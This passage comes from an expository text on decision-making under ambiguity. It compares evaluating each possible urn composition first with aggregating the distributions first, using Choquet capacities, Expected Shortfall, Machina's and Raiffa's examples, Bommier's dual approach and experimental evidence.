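This capacity does satisfy a weaker condition called *exactness*. A capacity is exact if ν(A) is the lowest chance of A over the core, for each event A separately. Van Oosten and Wang prove that a capacity is exact if and only if the Choquet mapping is the first-order infimum over the core. Supermodularity also requires that a single assignment in the core give nested events all their lowest chances. An even weaker condition than exactness is that the core contain at least one assignment, which is equivalent to ambiguity aversion as Van Oosten and Wang define it.

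### Quantiles and Expected Shortfall

Banks face the same choice of order when they assess a portfolio under several scenarios. In *Model Aggregation for Risk Evaluation and Robust Optimization*, Mao, Wang and Wu (2023) compared the "worst-case risk" approach, which evaluates each distribution and keeps the worst result, with a "model aggregation" approach, which builds one robust distribution and then evaluates it. They worked with losses, so the highest value was the worst. The discussion below restates their results for payments, where the lowest value is the worst.

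Their results cover two measures common in banking. *Value-at-Risk* is a quantile, such as the payment at the 10th percentile. *Expected Shortfall* is the average payment in the lowest part of the distribution, such as the lowest tenth. Neither is a statistic in Van Oosten and Wang's strict sense, because neither changes when payments in the upper part of the distribution improve. The two orders can therefore agree under these measures in cases where they would not under a strict statistic.

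Both orders always give the same result for a quantile with the first-order infimum. The infimum takes the lowest payment at each position, so its 10th percentile is the lowest 10th percentile among the compositions.

Expected Shortfall doesn't have this property. Aggregating first takes the lowest payment at each position and then averages these payments, which can come from different compositions. Evaluating first takes the average within each composition and then keeps the lowest average. The two are equal only if one composition is worst at every position in the relevant part of the distribution, which Mao and colleagues consider unlikely in applications.

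They obtained agreement by changing how distributions are aggregated. One distribution *second-order dominates* another if everyone who prefers more money and has a concave utility function, and so is not risk seeking, finds it at least as good. The *second-order infimum* is the best distribution that all the possible distributions dominate in this sense. It can be found from the average amount by which the payment falls short of a target t, counting zero whenever the payment reaches t. For every t, the second-order infimum's average shortfall equals the largest among the possible distributions.

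On the urn that is either all yellow or half red and half blue, this removes the disagreement for a risk-neutral bettor. A sure $3 second-order dominates an equal chance of $0 or $6, so the infimum is the equal chance, whose expected value is also $3.

A different urn shows a limit of the second-order approach. It holds 12 balls, and either all are yellow or three are red and nine are blue. An act pays $0 on red, $3 on yellow and $8 on blue. For targets t up to $4, the red-and-blue composition gives the largest gap, t/4. Above $4, the all-yellow composition gives the largest gap, t − 3. The second-order infimum is therefore $0 with chance 1/4 and $4 with chance 3/4. The act never pays $4, so this mapping breaks condition R3 and lies outside the Choquet family.

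If the measure is the average of the lowest half of payments, it is $3 for the all-yellow urn and $4 for the other urn, so evaluating first gives the lower of the two, $3. Aggregating first gives the infimum, for which the measure is ($0 + $4)/2 = $2.

The reason lies in a formula for Expected Shortfall. The average of the lowest share p of payments is

max over t of {t − G(t)/p},

where G(t) is the average gap below the target t. Evaluating first allows a separate target for each composition, here $3 for the all-yellow urn and $8 for the other. Aggregating first has to use the same target for both. The best common target is $4, which gives $2 under each composition. In mathematical terms, one order computes the minimum of a maximum and the other the maximum of a minimum.

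Those two quantities coincide if the set of distributions is *convex*, meaning that it contains every probability mixture of its members. Mao and colleagues prove this for any convex set with a second-order infimum. In the example, it is enough to add the two whole-ball compositions in between, one with 1 red, 8 yellow and 3 blue balls, and one with 2 red, 4 yellow and 6 blue. Under the latter, the lowest half of payments consists of $0 with chance 1/6 and $3 with chance 1/3, and averages $2. Adding compositions of this kind never changes the infimum, whether first-order or second-order, but it can lower the worst value over the compositions:

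| Measure | Lowest over two compositions | Lowest over all four | First-order infimum | Second-order infimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40th percentile | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $4.00 |
| Average of the lowest half | $3.00 | $2.00 | $1.50 | $2.00 |
| Expected value | $3.00 | $3.00 | $2.25 | $3.00 |
| Certainty equivalent, square-root utility | $3.00 | $3.00 | $1.69 | $2.25 |

The 40th percentile is higher after second-order aggregation than before it, which is possible because quantiles do not respect second-order dominance. Aggregating first is guaranteed to give a value no higher than evaluating first only if the measure respects the dominance order used to build the infimum.

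### Does anything else commute?

Mao and colleagues also prove a converse. They consider measures with three properties, again restated for payments:

- Adding a sure dollar to every payment adds a dollar to the value.
- Multiplying every payment by a positive number multiplies the value by that number.
- If a sequence of distributions approaches a limit, their values cannot stay above the value of the limit.

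Among these measures, only quantiles agree with first-order aggregation on every set made up of all mixtures of finitely many distributions. Only Expected Shortfall agrees with second-order aggregation on all such sets.

Expected value lacks the third property, so its agreement with second-order aggregation in the table is not a counterexample. A bet that pays $n with probability 1/n and $0 otherwise has an expected value of $1 for every n, but its distribution approaches a sure $0 as n grows. These bets also show that expected value can disagree with second-order aggregation when payments have no upper limit, because the second-order infimum of the whole family is a sure $0 while every bet in it has an expected value of $1. When payments are bounded, as on any urn with fixed prizes, expected value always agrees with second-order aggregation.

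Expected utility with a curved utility function generally lacks the first or second property, so the theorem does not cover it. The square-root row of the table shows that it can disagree with both kinds of aggregation, even with the mixed compositions added.

The difference between the orders can be large when little is known. Suppose a bettor knows only that a payment has mean 0 and variance 1. Mao and colleagues derived formulas for this case, which give the following values in dollars:

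| Measure | Evaluate first, keep the lowest | First-order infimum | Second-order infimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0 | −1.57 | 0 |
| 10th percentile | −3.00 | −3.00 | −1.33 |
| Average of the lowest tenth | −3.00 | −6.22 | −3.00 |
| Dual theory, g(p) = p² | −0.58 | −2.36 | −0.79 |
| Disappointment aversion, double weight | −0.35 | −2.03 | −0.35 |

The first-order infimum is extremely pessimistic here. At position p it pays −√((1 − p)/p), which is −$3 at the 10th percentile, −$1 at the median and −$0.33 at the 90th. Every payment is a loss, even though every distribution in the set breaks even on average, because the low payment at each position comes from a different distribution.

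In the last row, payments below the certainty equivalent count double, as in the example of Gul's theory. The agreement with second-order aggregation here depends on all the distributions having the same mean, so it doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem, which requires agreement on every set of mixtures.

With real data, the gap can be much smaller. Mao and colleagues fitted three standard distributions to the daily losses on Apple shares from January 2019 to August 2021 and added the observed distribution as a fourth. The normal distribution had the largest losses at every percentile from the 95th to about the 96.9th, so both orders gave the same averages for losses within that range. When the range extended further, other distributions had larger losses at some percentiles, and aggregating first gave a higher estimate of risk.

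They also used both orders to choose portfolios of 20 stocks over about 300 trading days, with second-order aggregation and a small allowance for error in the fitted distribution. With the dual-theory measure g(p) = p², the annualised return was 32.8% when evaluating first and 33.8% when aggregating first. One period of this length isn't enough to show which order is better for an investor. Their formulas predict this similarity, because the two optimisation problems differ only in the size of the penalty for model error, and that penalty was small.

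## Which choices can tell the two orders apart?

A choice involving a single one-prize bet cannot distinguish the two orders. An evaluate-then-aggregate (ETA) bettor values B at between $0 and $6, so some chance q makes "$6 with chance q, otherwise $0" worth exactly as much. An aggregate-then-evaluate (ATE) bettor with the same statistic who settles on that q gives B the same value. For a risk-neutral bettor, for example, a 0.293 chance of blue makes B worth $1.76, the same as in the square-root smooth model.

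### Changing the prize

Changing the prize can help tell the two orders apart. In a Choquet ATE model, cumulative dominance requires q, the spinner chance that matches a bet on blue, to be the same for every prize, but an ETA bettor may have a different q for a $1 bet than for a $100 bet.

For a risk-neutral bettor, q is the value of the bet divided by the prize:

| Model | q for $1 on blue | q for $6 | q for $100 |
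|---|---|---|---|
| Choquet ATE, ν(blue) = 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| α-maxmin, α = 0.8 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Smooth, φ(z) = √z | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.293 |
| Smooth, φ(z) = −e^(−z) | 0.314 | 0.231 | 0.037 |
| Variational, quadratic penalty | 0.311 | 0.200 | 0.013 |

Multiplying the prize by 100 multiplies every entry in the list of values by 100. With the square root, q depends only on the ratios between entries, so it stays the same. With the exponential φ, q depends on the differences in dollars, and with $100 at stake these are so large that the bettor would rather have a known 4% chance than bet on blue. In the variational model, the penalties stay the same as the stakes grow, so the worst composition determines the bet's value once the stakes are large enough.

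If q changes with the prize, that therefore rules out Choquet ATE for every statistic, but not an ATE mapping that violates R3. A constant q rules out neither order, because α-maxmin and the square-root smooth model also keep q constant.

### A test with three payments

Two bettors can agree on every one-prize bet and still disagree about acts with three payments. Take these acts on the 90-ball urn:

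| Act | Red | Blue | Yellow | Expected value with x blue balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | $0 | $6 | $3 | 2 + x/30 |
| G | $6 | $3 | $0 | 2 + x/30 |

F and G have the same expected value as each other under each of the 61 compositions, so every risk-neutral ETA bettor is indifferent between them, whichever aggregator the bettor uses. For example, the smooth model with a square-root φ and equal weights values both acts at $2.97.

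Now give a risk-neutral Choquet ATE bettor the matching probabilities of that smooth model. These are 0.2935 for blue and 0.6516 for red or blue, along with the known 1/3 for red and 2/3 for blue or yellow. The two bettors now put the same value on every bet that pays one prize or nothing. To value F and G, the Choquet bettor adds up two steps of $3 each:

- F pays more than $0 on blue or yellow and more than $3 on blue, so it is worth 3 × (0.6667 + 0.2935) = $2.88.
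- G pays more than $0 on red or blue and more than $3 on red, so it is worth 3 × (0.6516 + 0.3333) = $2.95.

This bettor values G about 7 cents more than F. Each act has one step with a known chance and one with an unknown chance. Ambiguity lowers the value of F, whose unknown chance averages one third, by 12 cents, but it lowers the value of G, whose unknown chance averages two thirds, by less than 5 cents.

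A strict preference rules out every risk-neutral ETA model on these compositions, but indifference doesn't rule out Choquet ATE. A risk-neutral Choquet bettor is indifferent whenever adding red to blue raises the capacity by exactly one third. For example, a capacity of 0.25 for blue and 0.58 for red or blue gives both acts a value of $2.75.

If a bettor uses expected utility but isn't risk neutral, the experimenter can replace the $3 with the certainty equivalent of a coin toss between $6 and $0, which is $1.50 under square-root utility. The two acts then have the same expected utility under every composition, so ETA again implies indifference.

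### What people choose

With this adjustment, F and G are a version of a problem by Mark Machina. *Ambiguity Aversion with Three or More Outcomes* (Machina, 2014) makes the general point that two-outcome urn bets cannot reveal how people feel about ambiguity at different levels of payment. The unknown mix determines the odds between the middle and top payments in F, and between the bottom and middle payments in G. Machina suggested that a pessimistic bettor might prefer F.

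*Testing Axiomatizations of Ambiguity Aversion* (Chen and Schonger, 2019) found the opposite tendency in a laboratory experiment with 91 participants in Zurich. Chen and Schonger needed each person's certainty equivalent for the middle payment. Asking for it directly would have given people a reason to exaggerate, since a higher answer would have improved the later bets, so they put a randomly drawn amount in a sealed envelope beforehand and asked for instructions covering every amount it might contain. Only 12 participants said they were indifferent at their own certainty equivalent. Of the others, more preferred the G type than the F type.

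This is evidence against ETA with expected utility, but not against ETA with every statistic. Chen and Schonger explain their result with Segal's recursive model and Gul's disappointment aversion, which together form an ETA model. Suppose payments below the certainty equivalent count double, so that a coin toss for $6 is worth $2, and use $2 as the middle payment. If the urn holds either no blue balls or 60, with equal chances, the values are:

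| Act | No blue balls | 60 blue balls | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | $1.00 | $3.00 | $1.67 |
| G | $1.20 | $2.80 | $1.73 |

The bettor prefers G because its value varies less between the two urns. Chen and Schonger also found, as this explanation predicts, that participants were more likely to be indifferent if their answers to an Allais problem were consistent with expected utility.

They also ran an online version in which the coin toss itself replaced the middle payment. In one session, 58% of 213 participants chose the G type, and in another, 64% of 432 did. Both acts in this version pay either the prize or nothing, and their chances of winning are equal under every composition. So an ETA bettor must be indifferent whatever the statistic or aggregator, and so must an ATE bettor who builds the representative distribution from the possible distributions. A Choquet bettor could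 still have a strict preference, because a capacity can assign different values to events that are equally likely under every composition.

But the online result is weak evidence for Choquet ATE because, as Chen and Schonger note, people may not treat a coin toss embedded in an act as part of the act's overall odds. Someone who doesn't combine the coin with the draw isn't comparing the distributions that either order starts from.

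### How little the unrestricted frameworks exclude

Even a clear preference between F and G would fit either framework if nothing restricted the frameworks' ingredients. This follows from the definitions for any preference over acts on the three colours that never ranks a higher-paying act lower, always prefers a larger sure amount, and gives every act a certainty equivalent.

For ETA, Van Oosten and Wang define the list of values over all probability assignments, not just the 61 that fit the urn's description, so it includes entries for an all-red, an all-blue and an all-yellow urn. For F these entries are its payments, $0, $6 and $3. The aggregator can use only those three entries and return whatever certainty equivalent the bettor gives to an act with those payments. This aggregator satisfies their conditions because higher payments never lower the result. Any statistic works, since the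 only values used are those of sure amounts.

For ATE, the mapping can assign each act a sure payment equal to its certainty equivalent. Any statistic then ranks the acts correctly. The smooth bettor is therefore also an ATE bettor, one who maps both F and G to a sure $2.97. The mapping satisfies R1, and it satisfies R2 if the certainty equivalents change continuously with the payments.

ETA regains content when the models have to fit the known facts and choices with known odds determine the statistic. With 30 red balls in every urn and expected utility, an act that pays r on red, b on blue and y on yellow has a list that runs in a straight line between two values:

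- (u(r) + 2u(y))/3 with no blue balls
- (u(r) + 2u(b))/3 with 60 blue balls.

Acts with the same two end values must be equally good. For a risk-neutral bettor, both F and G run from $2 to $4.

In ATE, the corresponding restriction on known odds is risk conformity, but that alone still lets ATE turn ambiguous acts into sure payments. Adding R1 blocks this particular construction. For example, B never pays more than an act that pays $6 on blue or yellow, so B's distribution must not be better than a 2/3 chance of $6. A sure $1.50 fails this test because it always pays something.

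Adding R2 and R3 restricts the mapping much further, to a Choquet mapping. On the urn, only four events have unknown odds, so four matching probabilities fully describe the mapping.

### Machina's reflection example

Machina proposed a harder test for Choquet models in 2009. An urn holds 100 numbered balls. Fifty carry a 1 or a 2 and fifty carry a 3 or a 4, with both splits unknown. The payments below come from Dillenberger and Segal (2015), in *Recursive Ambiguity and Machina's Examples*:

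| Act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| K | $4,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| Mirrored K | $0 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Mirrored J | $0 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |

Nothing in the description distinguishes one end of the urn from the other, so an act and its mirror image should be equally good. But J and K expose the bettor to ambiguity in different ways. K pays $4,000 on every ball in one half of the urn, and either $8,000 or nothing on the balls in the other half, where the split is unknown. J has an unknown split in both halves, but the two possible payoffs within each half differ by only $4,000. Machina argued that people could reasonably prefer one to the other.

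A Choquet ATE bettor who respects the symmetry must be indifferent among J, K and their mirror images. J and K both pay more than $0 on 1, 2 or 3, and their mirror images do so on 2, 3 or 4, which has the same capacity by symmetry. Each act pays more than $4,000 on just one number, either 2 or 3, and these also have the same capacity. All four acts therefore have the same representative distribution, so they have the same value under every statistic.

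Choquet ATE rules out the pattern Machina had in mind even without symmetry. J and K have the same chance of paying more than $0, so J is better exactly when 2 has a higher capacity than 3. The same condition makes mirrored K better than mirrored J. A bettor who prefers J to K and mirrored J to mirrored K therefore violates Choquet ATE, as does one who prefers both versions of K. Choquet expected utility has this property, called *tail-separability*, and changing the statistic cannot remove it because the argument uses only stochastic dominance.

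### Which evaluate-first models fail too?

Baillon, L'Haridon and Placido showed in 2011 that Machina's examples also cause difficulties for maxmin, α-maxmin, variational preferences and the smooth model. These models all use expected utility within each composition. They can allow a strict preference for J, but if the bettor is averse to ambiguity, they cannot allow one for K.

The reason is easiest to see for a risk-neutral bettor. With b balls numbered 2 and c balls numbered 3, the expected values are

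- J: 2,000 + 40b + 40c
- K: 2,000 + 80c
- mirrored K: 2,000 + 80b.

J's value is halfway between those of K and mirrored K under every composition. K and mirrored K are equally good by symmetry. Under uncertainty aversion in Gilboa and Schmeidler's sense, an average of two equally good lists is at least as good as either, so J is at least as good as K. If b and c are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 50, J is worth $3,865 and K $3,732 under the smooth model with a square-root φ. Other utility functions change the weights in the average, but J is still at least as good as K. Under α-maxmin, J is at least as good as K when α is at least one half.

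Evaluate-then-aggregate can produce the opposite preference if the aggregator does not reward averaging. *Machina's Reflection Example and VEU Preferences* (Siniscalchi, 2008) discusses the example using *vector expected utility*, which takes expected utility under baseline probabilities and adjusts it for exposure to ambiguity. Suppose a risk-neutral bettor starts from equal chances for the four numbers, which values both bets at $4,000. For each half of the urn, the bettor then deducts one eighth of the difference between the two possible payments, up to $500. J has $500 deducted for both halves and is worth $3,000, while K has it deducted for only one and is worth $3,500. This is still evaluate-then-aggregate because the deductions depend only on expected values under different compositions.

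Changing the statistic can also make K better than J. Dillenberger and Segal use Segal's recursive model with disappointment aversion, giving disappointing payments 20% extra weight. Their bettor considers four compositions equally likely. In each, one half of the urn splits 10–40 or 40–10 and the other splits evenly. The bettor then values K at $3,745 and J at $3,744. The example shows only that the model permits a preference for K.

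Machina's other 2009 example uses 101 balls, of which 50 carry a 1 or a 2 and 51 carry a 3 or a 4:

| Act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Value in the recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | $8,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $5,799 |
| M | $8,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $5,773 |
| L′ | $12,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $5,497 |
| M′ | $12,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $0 | $5,513 |

L's known odds may outweigh the slight advantage that the extra ball gives M. L′ and M′ are both ambiguous, so the extra ball may be enough to make M′ preferable. Choquet ATE rules out preferring both L to M and M′ to L′, for every statistic, because both choices depend on whether "1 or 2" has a higher capacity than "1 or 3". The values in the last column follow from Dillenberger and Segal's assumptions that the first 50 balls split evenly and that the other 51 are equally likely to be all 3s or all 4s.

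### How people choose in Machina's examples

In *Betting on Machina's reflection example* (2010), L'Haridon and Placido tested the reflection example and found that over 70% of subjects violated tail-separability. This is well above the 50% rate of apparent violations expected if subjects were indifferent and picked at random in each pair. A later experiment on both examples, reported in *Testing Ambiguity and Machina Preferences within a Quantum-theoretic Framework for Decision-making*, partially confirmed the preferences Machina had suggested.

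These results are stronger evidence against the Choquet mapping than against ATE itself. Suppose a risk-neutral bettor takes the second-order infimum over Dillenberger and Segal's four compositions, an ATE procedure that violates R3. The bettor then values J at $3,400 and K at $2,800, because K's worst composition is worse than J's. So without R3, an ATE bettor can have a strict preference in the reflection example. However, the four matching probabilities that describe a Choquet bettor on the three-colour urn are then no longer enough to predict choices such as F against G.

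## Must an act that is at least as good under every composition be preferred?

Every ETA bettor respects model-wise dominance, the principle that if one act is at least as good as another under every composition, it is at least as good overall. An ATE bettor need not respect it, because they compare the acts' representative distributions instead of comparing the acts under each composition.

Acts F and G on the 90-ball urn have the same expected value under all 61 compositions. Let F⁺ be act F with 5 cents added to every payment:

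| Act | Red | Blue | Yellow | Expected value with x blue balls | Choquet ATE value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F⁺ | $0.05 | $6.05 | $3.05 | 2.05 + x/30 | $2.93 |
| G | $6.00 | $3.00 | $0.00 | 2.00 + x/30 | $2.95 |

The last column shows the values for the risk-neutral Choquet bettor who valued F at $2.88. This bettor prefers G to F⁺, although F⁺ is worth 5 cents more in every possible urn. A risk-neutral ETA bettor can't prefer G in this case.

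State-by-state dominance, which compares the payments on each colour, is a much weaker requirement. Van Oosten and Wang point out that ETA always meets it, and that ATE does if the mapping satisfies R1. The requirement doesn't apply to this pair, because G pays more on red and F⁺ pays more on blue and yellow.

### The two-stage setting

Model-wise dominance is a version of an axiom that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963. In their setting, uncertainty resolves in two stages. First, an ambiguous source, such as a horse race, determines the state. Then a device with known odds, such as a roulette wheel, determines the payment. An act therefore gives the bettor a lottery in each state. Under their *monotonicity* axiom, one act is at least as good as another overall if its lottery is at least as good in every state.

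The strength of this axiom depends on what the second stage contains. If the state is the colour of the ball and each colour brings a sure payment, the axiom is just state-by-state dominance. If the state is the composition of the urn and the draw is the lottery, it is model-wise dominance. In the second case, whether one act is at least as good as another under a given composition depends on the bettor's own taste for risk. F⁺ dominates G for a risk-neutral bettor, but neither act dominates for a bettor with square-root utility, because F⁺ has the higher expected utility when there are no blue balls (1.24 against 0.82) and G has the higher when there are 60 (1.97 against 1.71).

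Most of the ambiguity literature adopted the monotonicity axiom along with Anscombe and Aumann's setting. David Schmeidler's original version of Choquet expected utility weakened their independence axiom to allow for ambiguity but kept monotonicity, as did Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin model.

### Bommier's dual approach

In *A Dual Approach to Ambiguity Aversion*, Antoine Bommier (2014) instead replaced monotonicity with a weaker axiom, monotonicity with respect to first-order stochastic dominance. One act must be at least as good as another if its lottery first-order dominates the other's in every state. The axiom applies only when everyone who prefers more money to less would agree, state by state, on which lottery is better, so whether it applies no longer depends on the bettor's taste for risk.

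Only one of the two axioms applies to F⁺ and G. With 30 blue balls, F⁺ dominates G. With no blue balls, F⁺ is more likely to pay more than $1, but only G can pay $6, so neither dominates the other. Bommier's axiom therefore allows the bettor to choose G.

From this axiom and others, Bommier derived a two-step representation. The bettor first aggregates the possible distributions into what Bommier calls "equivalent unambiguous beliefs", then uses their preferences over known risks to value those beliefs. This is the ATE order, with the equivalent unambiguous beliefs as the representative distribution.

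Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, write out the case in which a capacity v over the states does the aggregating. For each amount t:

1. Find the chance that the act pays more than t in each state.
2. Combine these chances with a Choquet integral over the states. The result is the chance that the representative distribution exceeds t.
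3. Once this is done for every t, take the expected utility of the distribution.

Schmeidler's two-stage model has the same ingredients, but it evaluates first: it takes the expected utility within each state, then applies the Choquet integral to those utilities. The version that applies one capacity to all events at once aggregates first. Sarin and Wakker showed by example in 1992 that the two versions can differ, and Bommier later treated the difference systematically.

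If the states are the compositions, the first-order infimum and Izhakian's formula follow the same steps but combine the chances differently at step 2. All these mappings satisfy Bommier's axiom because a higher chance under every composition never lowers the combined chance.

The 2014 paper studied saving behaviour. The journal version, *A dual approach to ambiguity aversion* (2017), applies the framework to portfolio choice, which Bommier offers as evidence that it is tractable as well as intuitive.

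### Raiffa's coin

Take an urn of 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. A bettor who dislikes unknown odds may value a $10 bet on red, and a $10 bet on black, below a $10 bet on a fair coin. Raiffa's argument takes a simpler form on this urn. Let the coin pick the colour: on heads, bet on red; on tails, bet on black. With x red balls, the chance of winning is

½ × x/100 + ½ × (100 − x)/100 = ½,

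whatever x is. The ambiguity seems to have gone.

An ETA bettor who considers these 101 compositions, and takes the coin to be independent of the urn, must agree, because the bet has the same distribution as a plain bet on heads under every composition, so the two have identical lists of values. Bommier's axiom leads to the same conclusion, since equal distributions weakly dominate each other.

His model parts company with ETA on a slightly altered bet, which Monet and Vergopoulos use:

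| Bet | Heads, red | Heads, black | Tails, red | Tails, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | $10 | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Red | $10 | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Raiffa's | $10 | $0 | $0 | $10 |
| Altered | $10 | $1 | $0 | $9 |

The altered bet is a coin toss between $10 and $0 if the ball is red, and between $9 and $1 if it is black. Both tosses are worth $5 to a risk-neutral bettor so, by model-wise dominance, the altered bet is exactly as good as a bet on heads.

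Suppose the capacity gives red and black 0.4 each. In Bommier's model the altered bet then has these chances:

| Payment | If red | If black | Representative distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| $9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| $1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| $0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |

Treating red and black as equally likely would give each payment a probability of 0.25. Bommier's bettor, being cautious, shifts 0.05 of probability from $10 to $9 and another 0.05 from $1 to $0, which lowers the expected value to $4.90. Adding 5 cents to every payment makes the bet worth $5.05 whichever colour comes out, but this bettor values it at only $4.95 and still prefers a plain bet on heads, which is worth $5.

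A Choquet ATE bettor in Van Oosten and Wang's sense can even mark down Raiffa's own bet. Risk conformity fixes the capacity only for events that depend on the coin alone, whose odds are known. The event "heads and red, or tails and black" also depends on the ball, so its capacity can be 0.4 instead of 0.5. With a capacity of 0.4, Raiffa's bet is worth $4, no better than a bet on red.

### When the coin lands first

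Monet and Vergopoulos argue that it makes sense to mark down a bet that has an even chance of winning in every urn if the coin lands before anyone learns about the ball. After heads, the bettor holds a bet on red, and after tails, a bet on black. Either way, they face unknown odds on one colour, and such a bet is worth $4.

The conclusion reverses if the ball comes first. The bettor then needs heads after a red ball and tails after a black one. Either way, this is an ordinary even bet worth $5. Anscombe and Aumann's monotonicity condition starts from the ball in this way. Monet and Vergopoulos start from the coin, and require that an act be at least as good as another if it is at least as good after every result of the coin.

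Nobody who shows Ellsberg's pattern can accept both requirements. Raiffa's bet is as good as a bet on heads if we reason from the ball, and as good as a bet on red if we reason from the coin, given that red and black are equally good. Accepting both therefore makes a bet on red as good as a bet on heads, which contradicts the dislike of unknown odds in Ellsberg's pattern.

In the coin-first model, the bettor takes the Choquet expected utility of the act after each result of the coin, then averages over the results. The values with a capacity of 0.4 for each colour are:

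| Bet | Ball first, evaluate (Schmeidler) | Ball first, aggregate (Bommier) | Coin first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Red | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Raiffa's | $5.00 | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| Altered | $5.00 | $4.90 | $4.10 |

The last column also describes an ATE bettor. A Choquet integral is linear in its capacity, so averaging two Choquet integrals gives the same number as averaging the two capacities and integrating once. The averaged capacity of Raiffa's winning event is ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.4. Monet and Vergopoulos prove this equivalence in general, and call it "remarkable" because it does not hold in the ball-first order, where Schmeidler's and Bommier's columns differ.

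The coin-first model also changes the meaning of ambiguity aversion. Gilboa and Schmeidler described it as a liking for coin tosses between equally good ambiguous bets. In the coin-first model, it is a dislike of having an ambiguous event determine which of several equally good unambiguous bets one holds. Raiffa's bet fits both descriptions, because either the coin determines whether one bets on red or black, or the ball determines whether one bets on heads or tails. The coin seems to hedge against ambiguity in the first description, while the ball seems to introduce ambiguity in the second.

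With a supermodular capacity over the colours, the coin-first bettor is the most ambiguity averse of the three. As a result, a coin-first bettor with the capacity above would buy Raiffa's bet for less than $4 and take the other side of it for more than $6, but would not trade at prices in between. The other two bettors have no such gap because both value the bet at exactly $5 from either side.

Monet and Vergopoulos regard both timings as plausible. They concede that theirs has a limitation corresponding to Schmeidler's, because it cannot accommodate a bettor who values the coin as a hedge. They prefer it partly for what it implies about experiments that pay for one randomly chosen decision.

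Several experiments have offered people Raiffa's bet or something close to it. In one by Dominiak and Schnedler (2011), about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects were indifferent between red, black and the coin-chosen colour. Oechssler and Roomets (2021) raised the payments on the coin-chosen colour until it beat a plain coin bet whichever ball came out, and about a third of subjects still took the plain coin bet. These results fit the coin-first model better than the ball-first ones. But when Oechssler and colleagues (2019) varied the announced timing, it made no apparent difference. About a third of the ambiguity-averse subjects chose Raiffa's type of bet whichever timing was announced. So if people reason from the coin, they don't do so because they were told it lands first.

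### Reasons to accept the principle, and to resist it

The best argument for model-wise dominance is that a bettor who violates it can lose money by trading before and after the urn is opened. Suppose the Choquet bettor holds F⁺ and pays 2 cents to swap it for G. Somebody then counts the balls. Whatever the count, the odds are now known and F⁺ is worth 5 cents more than G, so the bettor will pay up to 5 cents to swap back. They end up holding F⁺ again with up to 7 cents less, which they could have predicted before the first swap.

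Repeated draws also favor F⁺. Over thousands of draws from the same urn, with the ball returned each time, F⁺ earns about 5 cents more per draw than G, whatever the urn's composition.

However, a bettor who respects the principle can lose money through a similar sequence of trades. An evaluate-first bettor with a bet on red, worth $4, will pay up to $1 to let a coin decide between red and black. Once the coin has landed, they hold a bet on a single colour, again worth $4, so the hedge they paid for is gone before the draw. The usual defence is that a sensible person judges the whole plan in advance and doesn't revalue it halfway through, but this defends the aggregate-first bettor equally well.

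Model-wise dominance also assumes that the trade-offs a bettor makes with known odds still apply within each composition when the bettor doesn't know the composition. But someone might be risk neutral when the odds are known and still care which odds are unknown. G has a known one-third chance of its top prize, while the corresponding chance for F⁺ could be anything from 0 to two thirds. Preferring G for that reason doesn't seem confused, though it violates model-wise dominance. It doesn't violate Bommier's axiom, which requires no trade-offs.

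So the principle is compelling when the urn will be opened before the bettor's last decision, or when it will be used many times. It is much less compelling for a single draw from an urn that stays shut, where the payment depends only on the colour drawn. Rejecting Bommier's weaker axiom as well is harder to defend, because the bettor then turns down an act whose distribution is at least as good in every urn, by anyone's standards. The coin-first model violates this axiom, and the main argument for allowing that is the reasoning from the coin.

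This depends on which compositions the bettor accepts. With 0.4 for each colour, the coin-first bettor's capacity is supermodular, so by Van Oosten and Wang's Theorem 6, valuing each bet by its worst case over a set of models gives the same choices. In one of these models, red has a 40% chance after heads and a 60% chance after tails, as though the urn could change in response to the coin, and Raiffa's bet wins only 40% of the time. A bettor who suspects something like this satisfies model-wise dominance relative to the models they suspect, and violates it only relative to what the experimenter told them.

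### Two draws from the unknown urn

Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, tested a bet in which ambiguity can only help. An urn holds red and blue balls. The subject draws one, puts it back, draws again, and wins $3 if the colours match. If the share of red is p, the chance of winning is

p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)².

The chance of winning is exactly one half for a 50–50 urn and higher for every other mix. For example, it is 52% for an urn with 60 red balls in 100. An ETA bettor must therefore find two draws from an unknown urn at least as good as two draws from a known 50–50 urn. Anyone who satisfies Bommier's axiom must do the same, because with a single prize, a higher chance of winning gives a dominating distribution.

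Jabarian and Lazarus recruited 880 people through the online platform Prolific, representative of the United States in age and gender. They kept 708 and dropped the others for failing a comprehension quiz or an attention check, or for giving two valuations of the same bet that differed by more than $1. Subjects stated certainty equivalents on a list from $0 to $3 in 10-cent steps, twice for most bets. Three randomly chosen bets counted for payment.

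| Bet | Chance of winning | Average certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| One draw, known urn | 50% | $1.18 |
| Two draws, known urn | 50% | $1.10 |
| Two draws, unknown urn | at least 50% | $1.01 |

For the two-draw bets, 44.6% of subjects valued the known urn more highly, and on average subjects would pay 8.5% more for it. The 55% in the paper's abstract comes from comparing the unknown urn with a simpler bet, a single draw from the known urn. Some of the 44.6% may be noise in the valuations, but the average gap of 8.6 cents is more than seven times its standard error.

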